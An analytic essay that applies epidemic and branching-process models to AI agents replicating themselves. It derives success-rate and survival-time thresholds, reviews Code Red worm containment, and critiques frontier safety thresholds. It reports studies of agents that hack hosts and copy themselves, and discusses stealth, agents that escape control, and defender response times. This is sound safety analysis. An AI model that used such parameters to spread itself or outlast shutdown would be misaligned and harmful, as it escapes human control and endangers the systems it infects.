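# Deriving autonomous-replication capability thresholds from population-growth models

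## Replicating AI agents, population growth and capability thresholds

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself on other computers, with each copy able to do the same. The systems discussed here are AI agents, which are running AI models together with the software that lets them act, for instance by typing commands into a computer. Ordinary malware has spread in a comparable way for decades. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) defines a computer worm as malware that spreads across a network by copying itself from one machine to another. Older worms such as WannaCry used flaws that their makers had chosen in advance, so repairing those flaws could stop them. A worm containing an AI agent can work out a separate attack for each machine it targets.

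Once an AI agent's copies make copies of their own, the agents form a population, which grows if new agents start faster than old ones stop. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes possible consequences ranging from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and warns that the spread of such agents may be especially hard to reverse. Biologists use simple mathematics to work out whether a population will grow. If the same mathematics applies to agents, it might show how capable an agent must be before its copies could sustain their numbers, and so at what capability level an AI developer should start to require stronger safeguards.

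### What counts as a working copy

An agent that spreads by breaking into computers must first find a host, meaning a computer or device on which it could run, and gain access to it. It must then install and start the model and the surrounding software. Installing the model means copying its weights, the large file of numbers that training produces, onto the host. Developers of "open-weight" models publish this file, while others keep it private. Finally, the new copy must be able to attempt all of these steps itself. Copied files don't add to the population unless they are run, and a running copy that cannot attack another host adds only itself.

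Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured these stages separately in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study for Palisade Research, a security research group. They tracked eight milestones, from finding a vulnerable web application to running a copy that answers requests, and separately examined whether a copy could attack the next machine. A model can break in far more often than it produces a working copy. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but ended with a responding copy in only two. It copied an open-weight model because it had no access to its own weights. A growth calculation based on its hacking success rate would have overestimated its replication rate about eighteenfold.

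Agents can add more agents by breaking into machines. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a theoretical paper from Harvard and NTT Research, also includes agents that steal credentials for a paid AI service and run more agents on it, or that recruit AI systems already running elsewhere. The paper counts active systems that can help add others, and it counts a controller with several subagents once if the whole acts as one system. Similarly, a working copy is a new agent that runs and can itself attempt to make further copies.

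### From one agent to a population

In an invented example, an agent makes one attempt after another to copy itself, each lasting an hour. One attempt in ten succeeds and adds one working copy. If such agents run for an average of eight hours before someone shuts them down, each makes an average of eight attempts and produces 0.8 copies. If they run for an average of twelve hours, each produces 1.2. The table defines the quantities in this example, and its first four definitions follow Crawley and Tanaka.

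| Quantity | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (q) | Probability that one attempt on a host yields working copies | 0.1 |
| Copies per success (κ) | Average number of working copies that one successful attempt adds | 1 |
| Attempt time (τ) | Average time one attempt takes | 1 hour |
| Loss fraction (μ) | Expected fraction of agents lost during one attempt time | 1/8 or 1/12 |
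| Survival time (L = τ/μ) | Average time an agent runs before its loss | 8 or 12 hours |
| Reproduction number (R = κq/μ) | Average number of working copies one agent makes before its loss | 0.8 or 1.2 |

Losses can occur when an agent is detected and shut down, uses up its computing budget, or has its stolen credentials expire. Survival time is the model's closest measure of stealth, though a clumsy agent can survive for a long time where nobody is monitoring for it.

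Demographers first used the reproduction number to count offspring, and epidemiologists then adopted it to count infections (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019, *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*). Epidemiologists expect an outbreak to continue if the number is above 1 and to end if it is below 1. The number usually depends on three factors: how long a person stays contagious, how many contacts that person has in a given time, and how likely each contact is to pass on the infection. For an AI agent, the counterparts are its survival time, the number of replication attempts it makes per hour, and its success rate.

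Suppose 100 agents start in each version of the example, and call the copies they make the first generation. With R at 0.8, the first generation has 80 agents, the second 64, the fifth about 33 and the tenth about 11. With R at 1.2, the same generations have 120, 144, about 249 and about 619. The population with R at 1.2 is self-sustaining because R is above 1, so its expected size grows without new agents from outside. The population with R at 0.8 dies out after producing about 400 copies in total, which could be enough to do harm.

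These are averages, and chance matters while a population is small. In the simplest random version of the model, every agent has the same constant chances of copying itself and of being shut down. If R is above 1, the descendants of a single founder die out with probability 1/R, which is five in six when R is 1.2. With 100 founders and the same R, the probability of extinction is about one in eighty million.

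Two agents can have the same R but replicate at very different speeds. Air and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes for each replication on the servers they used. On cheap home devices, a new copy might take days, according to Anthropic research summarised in Finance.ua's *ШІ-моделі можуть навчитися самостійно поширюватися через телевізори та розумні пристрої*. Both kinds of agent could have an R of 1.2, but the slow one would have to survive far longer, because R depends on how many replication attempts fit into a lifetime.

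Predicting an agent's success rate outside the laboratory also requires the usable share (v), which is the share of hosts tried that are both open to compromise and able to run the model. Researchers usually give an agent test machines that are all usable. If an agent succeeds on half of these machines, but only one in five machines outside the laboratory is usable, its success rate there is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the value used in the example. The models that Air and colleagues tested need hosts with powerful graphics processors (GPUs) and a lot of disk space. They think the main bottleneck to replication in the wild is probably finding exploitable servers that meet these requirements.

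R therefore describes an agent in a particular environment. For measles, Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible values from 3.7 to 203.3, and they attribute the range to differences in local behaviour and surroundings. R also typically averages over groups with different characteristics, and *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* demonstrates that this makes an overall value of 1 an unreliable sign of stability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all agents are on closely monitored machines with an R of 0.2, the other half are on neglected machines with an R of 1.5, and copies stay on the same kind of machine as their parents. The average R is 0.85, but the agents on the neglected machines are multiplying.

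### The forward and the backward question

The forward question is how large an agent's population would become, given its measured abilities. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator from Palisade that addresses this question. The simulator chains together the success rates and replication times from the experiments and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. A simulated run with Claude Opus reached 13,000 copies within twelve hours. Palisade's researchers call this an upper limit because the test machines had weak defences and the researchers had told the agents which ones to attack. A realistic estimate would also need the number of usable hosts, the starting population and some account of how defenders respond as the spread becomes visible.

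The backward question is which abilities would make the population grow at all. Answering it takes less information than answering the forward question, because the total number of hosts does not matter while the population is small, and no one has to choose a date at which to count the copies. One sets R equal to 1 and solves for the unknown. In the example, an agent that survives eight hours needs a success rate above 1 in 8, or 12.5%. If the success rate stays at 10%, the agent needs to survive for more than ten hours.

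The calculation gives a boundary between combinations of abilities, so it yields a required success rate only once the survival time is fixed. This is a weakness because survival time depends partly on the agent's skill at hiding and partly on how hard people look for it. If defenders take twelve hours to remove an agent instead of eight, the required success rate falls from 12.5% to about 8.3%. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts then moves from below the threshold to above it without any change in its abilities.

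### Capability thresholds and pass marks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities of its models to required safeguards. A capability threshold marks the point at which the developer has to strengthen its protections, such as its security against theft of the weights or its limits on what users can do with the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with frontier safety policies, nine of which used capability thresholds. A replication threshold concerns a model's ability to replicate, which only some of the policies METR reviewed cover.

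Developers ultimately want to limit risk, but they set thresholds on capabilities because, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. Someone must then link the capabilities to the risk, and that link is often loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gives OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but objects that the company does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition. For replication, a growth model offers a possible link, because the population stops needing a supply of new agents from outside once R rises above 1. However, R measures neither speed nor harm, so even a perfect estimate of it would be only part of a risk assessment.

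An alternative is to set the threshold as a pass mark on a benchmark, as Anthropic (2023) did in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stronger safeguards once a model passed at least 50% of a set of autonomy tasks, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task. Anthropic chose 50% as a conservative figure that should trigger the safeguards before a model became dangerous, but did not derive it from a growth calculation. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the resulting boundary "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk". Anthropic has since dropped replication from the thresholds for that level of safeguards, as Air and colleagues note.

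The difficulty is partly arithmetic. Under the one-in-ten rule, a model that succeeds at a task 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing it. Replication also requires every step in the chain to succeed, whereas an average over tasks lets success on some make up for failure on others. Anthropic's five placeholder tasks included building a simple worm for undefended machines and adding an administration page to web software. A model could pass half of such a list without being able to copy itself. If replication took five steps and an agent completed each with probability 0.5, independently of the others, it would complete all five about 3% of the time.

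RepliBench's 20 task families cover obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and holding on to it. The best model in AISI's first round of testing scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, with ten tries at each task, but AISI concluded that no model could yet perform every component. AISI reasons that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but that success on all of them would not guarantee that it can.

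A 50% success rate for the whole process, from first contact to working copy, would not be enough to determine whether a population of agents grows, because growth also depends on how many attempts each agent makes before it is lost. If each success produces one copy and each attempt takes an hour, an agent that lasts one hour has an R of 0.5, and one that lasts ten hours has an R of 5. A success rate of 5% is enough for growth if agents survive for more than twenty attempts. Pass marks do not account for losses. Anthropic stated that its 2023 tasks described what a model could do without any human effort to stop it. With no losses, any success rate above zero produces growth, so a 50% pass mark would not separate populations that grow from those that don't.

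Whether a growth model can supply a better threshold depends first on whether anyone can carry out the backward calculation for real agents, using measured success rates, attempt times and survival times. It also depends on whether the result is determined more by the agent or by its defenders. Plausible differences in how quickly people find and remove copies might change the required success rate by more than one generation of models differs from the next. If so, a developer who writes that rate into a safety framework is relying on a guess about other people's defences, even though the threshold looks like a measurement of its own model.

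## Code Red: threshold calculations for computer worms

In the early 2000s, computer scientists calculated the boundary between growth and extinction for ordinary computer worms. Their usual test case was Code Red, which spread through Microsoft web servers in July 2001. They had unusually good information about it, including its code, the rate at which it sent out attacks and hourly records of its spread.

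### The outbreak

On 18 June 2001, a security company published the flaw that Code Red would exploit, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July. Each infected machine generated lists of Internet addresses to attack, but a programming mistake made every machine generate the same lists. New copies therefore mostly attacked machines that earlier copies had already attacked, so the worm spread slowly.

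On 19 July a corrected version of the worm began attacking addresses at random. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. They mainly monitored a large block of unused addresses, since a computer that tried to reach a web server there was probably infected. The outbreak ended at midnight UTC because the worm's author had programmed it to stop spreading then.

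The two versions used the same flaw against the same machines. One caused an epidemic while the other was a minor nuisance only because they chose their targets differently.

### The logistic model

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a standard equation from epidemiology to the outbreak:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, t is time in hours, and K is the number of machines that one infected machine can infect per hour at the start, when nearly all targets are clean. The factor (1 − a) is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected, which shrinks as the worm spreads. When half are infected, half of the worm's hits on vulnerable machines land on ones it already has, so each copy infects new machines at half the original rate. Infections therefore follow an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially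 at first and levelling off as targets run out.

Staniford and colleagues found that a K of 1.8 matched the July data reasonably well, which means the number of infected machines initially doubled about every 23 minutes. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown compared their own counts with the same model using a K of 1.6, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes.

This model has no threshold because Staniford and colleagues assumed that infected machines stay infected. The worm therefore eventually reaches every vulnerable machine as long as K is above zero.

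### A limit on the number of scans

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) models a worm's spread as a branching process, which follows a population from one generation to the next and treats each member's number of offspring as random. It adds losses by having each infected machine drop out after scanning at most M addresses, chosen at random from the whole Internet. Each scan finds a vulnerable machine with probability p, the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Every vulnerable machine that the worm finds becomes infected.

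An infected machine therefore infects Mp others on average. By a standard theorem about branching processes, the worm is certain to die out if Mp is at most 1, and has some chance of continuing if Mp is greater than 1. The boundary is

M = 1/p

The Internet's address system at the time had 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, and Code Red could infect the machines at roughly 360,000 of them. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 11,930. If defenders had stopped every infected machine before it made 11,930 scans, Code Red would have died out. For Slammer, a later worm that could infect about 120,000 machines, Sellke and colleagues calculated a limit of 35,791.

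This is the backward calculation from the previous section. The success rate q is p, each success adds one copy (κ = 1), and the loss fraction μ is 1/M because a machine lasts for M attempts. The reproduction number κq/μ is then Mp. Sellke and colleagues fixed the success rate and solved for survival. Because they measured survival in attempts instead of hours, the limit does not depend on how fast the worm scans. A stealthy worm that makes one scan a minute has the same limit as one that makes a hundred a second, but takes longer to reach it.

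They also calculated how much damage a worm could do below the threshold. If each machine is limited to 10,000 scans, R is about 0.84. An outbreak that starts from ten machines then infects an average total of about 60 before it dies out, but the total varies widely. One simulated outbreak infected 55 machines and another about 300. There is a 99% chance that the total stays below 360. Halving the limit to 5,000 scans makes it 95% likely that no more than 27 machines are ever infected, including the original ten. A defender therefore has good reason to aim well below R = 1.

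Sellke and colleagues proposed enforcing such a limit. A network would count the different addresses that each computer contacted over a period such as a month, and disconnect any computer that reached the limit so that it could be thoroughly checked. In a 30-day record of 1,645 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% contacted fewer than 100 different addresses and the busiest contacted about 4,000. A limit of 5,000 would not have interrupted any of them. The scheme works because Code Red needed thousands of scans for each success and ordinary users make far fewer connections.

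### How fast defenders would have to react

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) calculated what a defence must achieve to contain a worm. It simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected one, and counted a defence as fully effective if it limited the worm to 1% of those machines for 24 hours. Chance in the first few infections greatly affected the results. Without any defence, the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but in 5% of simulations it infected at least 80%. The paper therefore required a defence to work in 95% of simulations.

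One defence they tested was a blacklist, in which every computer on the Internet starts to ignore an infected machine a fixed time after its infection. To contain the worm, this delay had to be under 20 minutes. At ten probes a second, a machine makes 12,000 probes in 20 minutes, which is almost exactly the limit that Sellke and colleagues later derived. Both groups assumed random scanning and the same 360,000 targets, so the agreement shows that the mathematics is consistent but is not independent evidence about the real Internet.

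The other defence was content filtering, in which the network learns to recognise the worm's traffic and blocks all of it. Filtering could start as late as two hours after the first infection and still hold the worm to 1% of the targets. The 20 minutes for blacklisting is a different kind of quantity, because blacklisting lowers R by shortening the working life of each infected machine. Filtering has no effect on R until it starts, and then it stops all spread at once, so the two hours are the time that unchecked growth takes to approach 1% of the targets. That time depends on how many machines start out infected and how many targets exist, so it is an answer to the forward question.

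Faster worms leave less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, a blacklist has to react within three minutes to keep infections to 10%, and a filter within 18 minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded from the 2001 Code Red outbreak that system administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. In that time, an infected machine that probes ten times a second makes 864,000 probes, enough to infect about 72 others while targets are plentiful.

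These deadlines also assume that the defence covers the whole Internet. When Moore and colleagues filtered only the 100 best-connected networks, which together carried roughly 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines, a worm sending 100 probes a second infected at least 18% of its targets, however short the reaction time. If 1% of paths stay open, each infected machine still infects another about every three hours, and can continue all day because filtering does not disinfect it. Filters at the edges of customer networks did worse. When three-quarters of those networks took part and the reaction time was two hours, a worm at Code Red's speed still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day.

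### Rates that change during the outbreak

A threshold calculation assumes that the success rate and the loss rate are fixed. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, argued that both changed during the one-day July outbreak. People cleaned infected machines, patched vulnerable ones and blocked the worm's traffic. The worm's flood of scans to random addresses also slowed its spread by overloading some of the routers that carried them.

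Their "two-factor" model includes both effects. If I is the number of machines currently infected and S the number still open to infection, then

dI/dt = (βS − γ)I

where β is the infection rate and γ is the rate at which infected machines drop out. The worm gains ground as long as βS/γ, which is its reproduction number at that moment, is above 1. Zou and colleagues let β fall as the number of infected machines rises, to represent congestion. S falls both because the worm infects machines and because people repair them, and the model has repairs speed up as infections accumulate and more people hear about the worm. With the values that they chose, βS/γ starts at 16 and eventually drops below 1. The number of active copies then declines, as it did in the last hours of 19 July. The logistic model cannot produce that decline.

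The model fits the data well, but Zou and colleagues chose its parameters to make it fit, and they said that predicting a future worm would require determining them beforehand. A starting value of 16 means that Code Red was far above the threshold for most of the day. Doubling the rate at which people cleaned machines would have left the early growth almost unchanged, so the growth curve contains little information about how much cleaning would have stopped the worm.

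The loss rate was still uncertain after the outbreak. Moore and Shannon wrote that "many" infected machines had been repaired, restarted or blocked during the day, but the later *Code-Red* paper uses "a few" in nearly the same sentence. Zou and colleagues put the number of these machines at more than 150,000, based on a chart by the same research group.

Estimates of the number of vulnerable machines also varied. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had found most of its possible targets by about 19:00 on 19 July, while Zou and colleagues estimated that it had found roughly 60%. The scan limit depends on the number of vulnerable machines, which Sellke and colleagues estimated using the number infected, acknowledging that this was a lower bound. If the 360,000 infected machines were only 60% of the vulnerable ones, for example, the total would be 600,000 and the limit would fall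 from 11,930 scans to about 7,160. An allowance of 10,000 scans, which looked safe in their calculations, would then give an R of 1.4.

Code Red became active again on 1 August, after many owners had repaired their machines. Staniford and colleagues found that K had dropped from 1.8 to 0.7, and inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little under 40% of July's. That would raise the scan limit to about 30,000. However, Moore and colleagues had been testing a daily random sample of the machines infected in July, and found that only 32% had been repaired before the second outbreak. If 68% were still vulnerable, the limit was about 17,500. The threshold rose by somewhere between 50% and 150% in less than two weeks, although the worm's code had not changed.

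### Uneven networks

All of these calculations assume that any infected machine can reach any other equally easily. This was a fair approximation for Code Red, as Zou and colleagues point out, because the worm attacked addresses at random. It fits email viruses of the same period less well, because they spread through people's address books and some people have far more contacts than others.

*Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (2001), by the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani, models this kind of unevenness. In the model, an infection passes along each connection at one rate, and infected machines recover at another and can then be reinfected. If all machines have a similar number of connections, the infection persists when the first rate divided by the second exceeds 1/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of connections. If the numbers vary widely, the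 threshold becomes ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩, where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared numbers. The squares appear because a machine with many connections is both more likely to catch the infection and able to pass it to more machines.

A few such hubs can greatly lower the threshold. In a hypothetical network, 99 of every 100 machines have two connections each and the hundredth has 200. The average is about four, so a calculation from the average gives a threshold of 0.25. The formula with squares gives about 0.01, 25 times lower. In scale-free networks, where a few machines have enormous numbers of connections, ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing as the network grows, and the threshold falls towards zero. In an infinitely large network of this kind, any infection could persist, however weakly it spread.

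Roessler (2001), in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, brought up the paper on a security mailing list less than three weeks after Code Red's July outbreak. Its result applies only loosely to real worms, because real networks are finite and so have thresholds that are low but not zero. Zou and colleagues also object to models with reinfection, since a repaired machine is usually immune to the same worm. Immunity limits how long an outbreak can last, but hubs still make it easier for one to start.

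An uneven spread of vulnerable machines across the address space has a similar effect. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that appeared that August, concentrated on addresses close to its own, where similar machines tend to cluster. Suppose that a block of 65,536 addresses contains 100 vulnerable machines, and that a worm inside it sends half of its scans there. With these invented numbers, R reaches 1 after about 1,300 scans, compared with 11,930 for scans spread over the whole Internet. The advantage disappears once the worm has infected most of the 100 machines. Staniford and colleagues considered this behaviour much harder to model than random scanning. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2008) later extended their branching process beyond random scanning.

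### From worms to AI agents

The condition Mp = 1 applies to AI agents without any change to the mathematics, but p is harder to estimate. The machines vulnerable to Code Red all had the same flaw, so researchers could count them, at least roughly, by watching which became infected. An agent that varies its attacks, like the one Guan and colleagues built, has no fixed set of vulnerable machines, because whether a machine is vulnerable depends partly on the agent's skill.

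Agents are more restricted than Code Red was in the machines they can run on. Code Red fit in the memory of ordinary home and office computers, whereas the models that Air and colleagues tested need powerful graphics processors. Even if an agent could break into many more kinds of machine than Code Red could, it might have far fewer to run on, and would then run out of targets sooner.

Code Red needed 11,930 attempts per success but could make them in 20 minutes. At the invented success rate from the previous section, an agent needs only ten attempts per success. If each takes 30 to 60 minutes, the time that Air and colleagues report for a replication, ten attempts take 5 to 10 hours. Although the agent's success rate is more than a thousand times higher, it has to survive 15 to 30 times longer than a Code Red infection to reach an R of 1.

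Slower spread gives defenders hours instead of minutes to respond, but two defences designed for worms would lose much of their value. A cap of 5,000 addresses a month would not affect an agent that needs to contact only a few dozen machines. Content filtering depends on every copy of the worm looking alike. Moore and colleagues note that if each infection needed its own signature, filtering would work no better than a blacklist. An agent that varies its attacks could come close to that case, and defenders would then have to find and stop the agents one machine at a time.

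## Agents that act alone: the success rate and survival time needed for growth

The worm calculations took the success rate as known and solved for survival time. For an AI agent both are uncertain, so a threshold has to cover every combination of the two, and Crawley and Tanaka give an equation that does this. Most of their paper is about agents that cooperate, but it begins with a simpler population in which each agent makes its own attempts without help from the others.

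### The growth equation

Take a population of N agents and follow it for one attempt time, τ. Each agent makes one attempt. A fraction q of the attempts succeed and each success adds an average of κ agents, so the expected number of additions is κqN. Over the same period the population loses a fraction μ of its members, or μN agents. Subtracting losses from additions gives the expected change:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

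The term dN/dt is the rate at which the population changes, for example in agents per hour. Multiplying it by τ gives the change per attempt time.

If 1,000 agents from the earlier invented example survive for an average of eight hours, they add 100 in the next hour and lose 125. If the average is twelve hours, they still add 100 but lose only about 83.

The population grows if κq is larger than μ, so the critical success rate is

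q = μ/κ

N does not appear in this formula because additions and losses are both proportional to it. The threshold is therefore the same for ten agents as for ten thousand, and Crawley and Tanaka conclude that agents acting alone have no critical population size. If μ is larger than κ, the critical rate is above 100%, so the population shrinks even if every attempt succeeds.

An agent that moves to a new host to avoid a shutdown adds nothing to N, though it does extend its own survival time.

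As long as the rates stay constant, the population changes exponentially:

N(t) = N(0) exp[(κq − μ)t/τ]

The growth rate, (κq − μ)/τ, equals (R − 1)/L, where L is the survival time. An agent that succeeds in half of its hourly attempts and survives four hours has an R of 2, and its population doubles in about 2.8 hours. An agent that succeeds in 1% of its hourly attempts and survives 200 hours also has an R of 2, but its population takes almost six days to double.

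### Trading success against survival

Since μ equals τ/L, the critical success rate can also be written as

q = τ/(κL)

An agent has time for L/τ attempts in an average lifetime. At the threshold, those attempts together produce one new agent, which replaces the original. The table shows the required success rates for attempts that take one hour. All values are illustrative.

| Survival time (L) | Required success rate if each success adds one agent (κ = 1) | Required success rate if each success adds five agents (κ = 5) |
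|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 10% |
| 10 hours | 10% | 2% |
| 100 hours | 1% | 0.2% |

Doubling the survival time has the same effect on R as doubling the success rate or halving the attempt time. A new model that is no better at breaking into computers could therefore cross the threshold by working twice as fast or staying hidden for twice as long. It could also cross by running more agents per success, for instance five on a stolen account where an older model ran one.

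Long survival times also make the threshold hard to test. An agent that survives for 100 hours needs to succeed only once in 100 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 1%, an evaluator would have to watch it fail about 300 times in a row.

### Hosts that the agent cannot use

If s is an agent's success rate on usable hosts and v is the share of hosts that are usable, then q = vs. When every host takes the same time, s has to exceed τ/(vκL). An agent that survives for ten hours would need a success rate above 10% on usable hosts if every host were usable, and above 50% if one in five were.

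That overstates the difficulty if the agent can reject unsuitable hosts quickly. Suppose that a full attempt takes time a and a rejection takes time b. The average time per host is then va + (1 − v)b. Using this as τ gives

s = [a + b(1 − v)/v] / (κL)

The fraction (1 − v)/v is the number of unsuitable hosts that the agent meets for each usable one. When one host in five is usable, that number is four. If each rejection takes three minutes, the agent spends an extra 12 minutes for every one-hour attempt, and the required s is 12%, compared with 50% if each rejection took a full hour. When one host in 100 is usable, the 99 three-minute rejections take almost five hours, and the required s is about 60%. If each of those rejections took a full hour, even an agent that always succeeded on usable hosts would fall far short of replacing itself within ten hours.

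Code Red could spread despite thousands of failures per success because each failure took only a fraction of a second. The time an agent loses on an unsuitable host depends on when it discovers the problem. It loses little if it can tell from outside that a machine has no exploitable flaw, but if it must break in before learning that the machine has no graphics processor, it loses most of the time a full attempt takes.

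### Attempts that end early

The growth equation assumes that new agents arrive at a steady rate. If an attempt takes an hour, an agent that disappears after half an hour is therefore counted as having half the chance of success of a full attempt. This overestimates its chance of success if an interrupted attempt produces nothing.

Suppose instead that an agent has to survive a whole interval before its attempt counts. Out of N agents, N(1 − μ) survive, and each survivor adds an average of κq. The population at the end of the interval is N(1 − μ)(1 + κq), which is larger than N only if

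κq > μ/(1 − μ)

With κ at 1 and μ at 0.5, the correction raises the required success rate from 50% to 100%. Half of the agents disappear in every interval, so each survivor has to add one agent to keep the population constant. With μ at 0.1, the required rate rises only from 10% to 11.1%, and with μ at 0.01 it barely changes. The correction therefore matters for agents that survive just a few attempts.

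The 100% figure also depends on how μ relates to survival time. If agents disappear at a constant rate and last two hours on average, about 39% disappear within the first hour, rather than 50%. The required success rate is 0.39/0.61, or about 65%. Reasonable versions of the same model give thresholds of 50%, 65% and 100% for an agent that survives two hours.

*AgentWorm* (2026) uses a growth condition that rearranges to the same threshold, μ/(1 − μ). It projects how a malicious instruction would spread among existing AI agents, assuming that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. Against the most resistant of the five models tested, the attack succeeded in 40% of trials. At that rate, each infected agent would infect two others per cycle, far above the threshold of about 0.05.

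However, the paper labels the two new infections per cycle "R0", which usually means infections over a whole infectious lifetime. The formula κq/μ would give a lifetime number of 40. *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures* points out that many quantities cross 1 exactly when R does. Infections per cycle is not one of them, because 0.1 would be enough for growth if operators cleaned 5% of agents per cycle, and two would be too few if they cleaned 70%.

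A new copy may also take time to become active. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) includes such a delay in a model of Zika virus. A mosquito that picks up the virus can infect people only if it survives an incubation period, so the formula for R includes the share of mosquitoes that do. If agents disappear at a constant rate and take an average of w hours to start up, the share of copies that become active is L/(L + w). When L is ten hours and w is two, this share is 83%, and the required success rate rises from 10% to 12%.

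### Average growth and the survival of one line

*AgentWorm* also states that any R0 above 1 "guarantees" a self-sustaining outbreak. Even with R correctly defined, this is true only on average, because any one founder's line can die out by chance.

A birth-death process, in which a population gains or loses one member at a time, gives the odds. Suppose κ is 1 and all agents have the same constant copying rate and the same constant loss rate. Copying is then R times as frequent as loss, so a founder copies itself before disappearing with probability R/(R + 1) and disappears without copying itself with probability 1/(R + 1).

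Call the probability that the founder's line dies out x. After a loss, the line is extinct. After a copy, there are two agents and both of their lines must die out, which has probability x². Therefore

x = 1/(R + 1) + x²R/(R + 1)

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/R. The extinction probability is 1 if R is at most 1, and 1/R, as given earlier, if R is larger. Whittle derived this result in 1955, according to *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models*. If R is above 1 and there are several founders whose lines develop independently, the probability that all the lines die out is 1/R raised to the power of the number of founders. Thompson and colleagues note that epidemiologists used this formula during the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic to estimate the chance of sustained transmission if the virus reached Nigeria.

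With R at 1.1, a single founder has a 9% chance of leaving a line that survives. A 95% chance requires an R of 20. With ten founders, an R of about 1.35 gives a 95% chance that at least one line survives, and with 100 founders, an R of about 1.03 is enough.

Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, use R to calculate how many infected individuals an outbreak needs before it is unlikely to die out by chance. For a large population of similar individuals, they find that the number is on the order of 1/log(R), or about ten when R is 1.1. At that R, ten founders still have a nearly 40% chance of extinction by the formula above.

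The growth equation averages surviving lines with extinct ones, so its prediction can be far from what anyone would observe. With R at 1.1 and a survival time of ten hours, it predicts that one founder will have 100 descendants running after about 19 days. By then, about 91% of such lines would be extinct and the others would average about 1,090 agents each. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* corrects for this in disease outbreaks by dividing the expected size by the survival probability. An evaluator who released single agents into a closed test network could see nine out of ten trials end with no agents left, even though the agent was above the threshold.

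A founder's chance of leaving a surviving line also depends on details that do not affect R. If each success adds five agents but successes are a fifth as frequent, a founder with an R of 1.1 has about a 3% chance, because it is more likely to disappear before its first success. Fixed lifetimes raise the chance. If every agent makes exactly ten attempts, perhaps because its stolen credentials always expire after ten hours, and each attempt has an 11% chance of adding one agent, R is still 1.1 but the founder's chance is about 20%.

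### Populations topped up from outside

A population with R below 1 dies out only if new agents stop arriving. They might keep arriving because agents repeatedly escape from a developer's control or because people release them deliberately. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, models this with a population that gains F new escapes in each generation:

N(next generation) = R × N(this generation) + F

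If R and F stay constant, the population settles at F/(1 − R). With R = 0.9 and F = 10 escapes per generation, it settles at 100 agents. Each generation, those 100 agents produce 90 successors, and ten new escapes bring the total back to 100. Starting from zero, the population reaches about 65 after ten generations.

The number of agents would vary around this level. *The ecological dynamics of the coronavirus epidemics during transmission from outside sources* models COVID-19 with infected people entering a country, and finds that the epidemic fluctuates around an equilibrium instead of going extinct, even with R0 below 1. If escapes occur at random and the rates are constant, the standard deviation for the 100 agents is about 32.

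If agents escape at a steady rate, the population becomes large before R reaches 1. Ten escapes per generation sustain 20 agents when R is 0.5, 100 when it is 0.9 and 1,000 when it is 0.99. A small improvement in an agent's abilities can therefore increase the population more when R is just below 1 than a much larger improvement when R is lower.

The consequences are worse if the source is growing, because the escaped population can then grow with it. In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 authorised agents and increases their number by 10% per generation. Escapes in each generation equal 1% of the authorised agents, and R among the escaped agents is 0.9. By Cadotte's formula, the escaped population approaches 5% of the authorised one and then grows at the same rate, doubling about every seven generations, even though each escaped agent's line of descendants is expected to die out.

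Malaria programmes face the same problem when travellers bring the disease into a country. Cohen, Moonen and colleagues (2010) calculate in *How absolute is zero?* that each imported case leads to an average of R/(1 − R) local cases, which is nine when R is 0.9. They also estimate R from the ratio of local to imported cases. For example, one local case for every three imported ones implies an R of 0.25.

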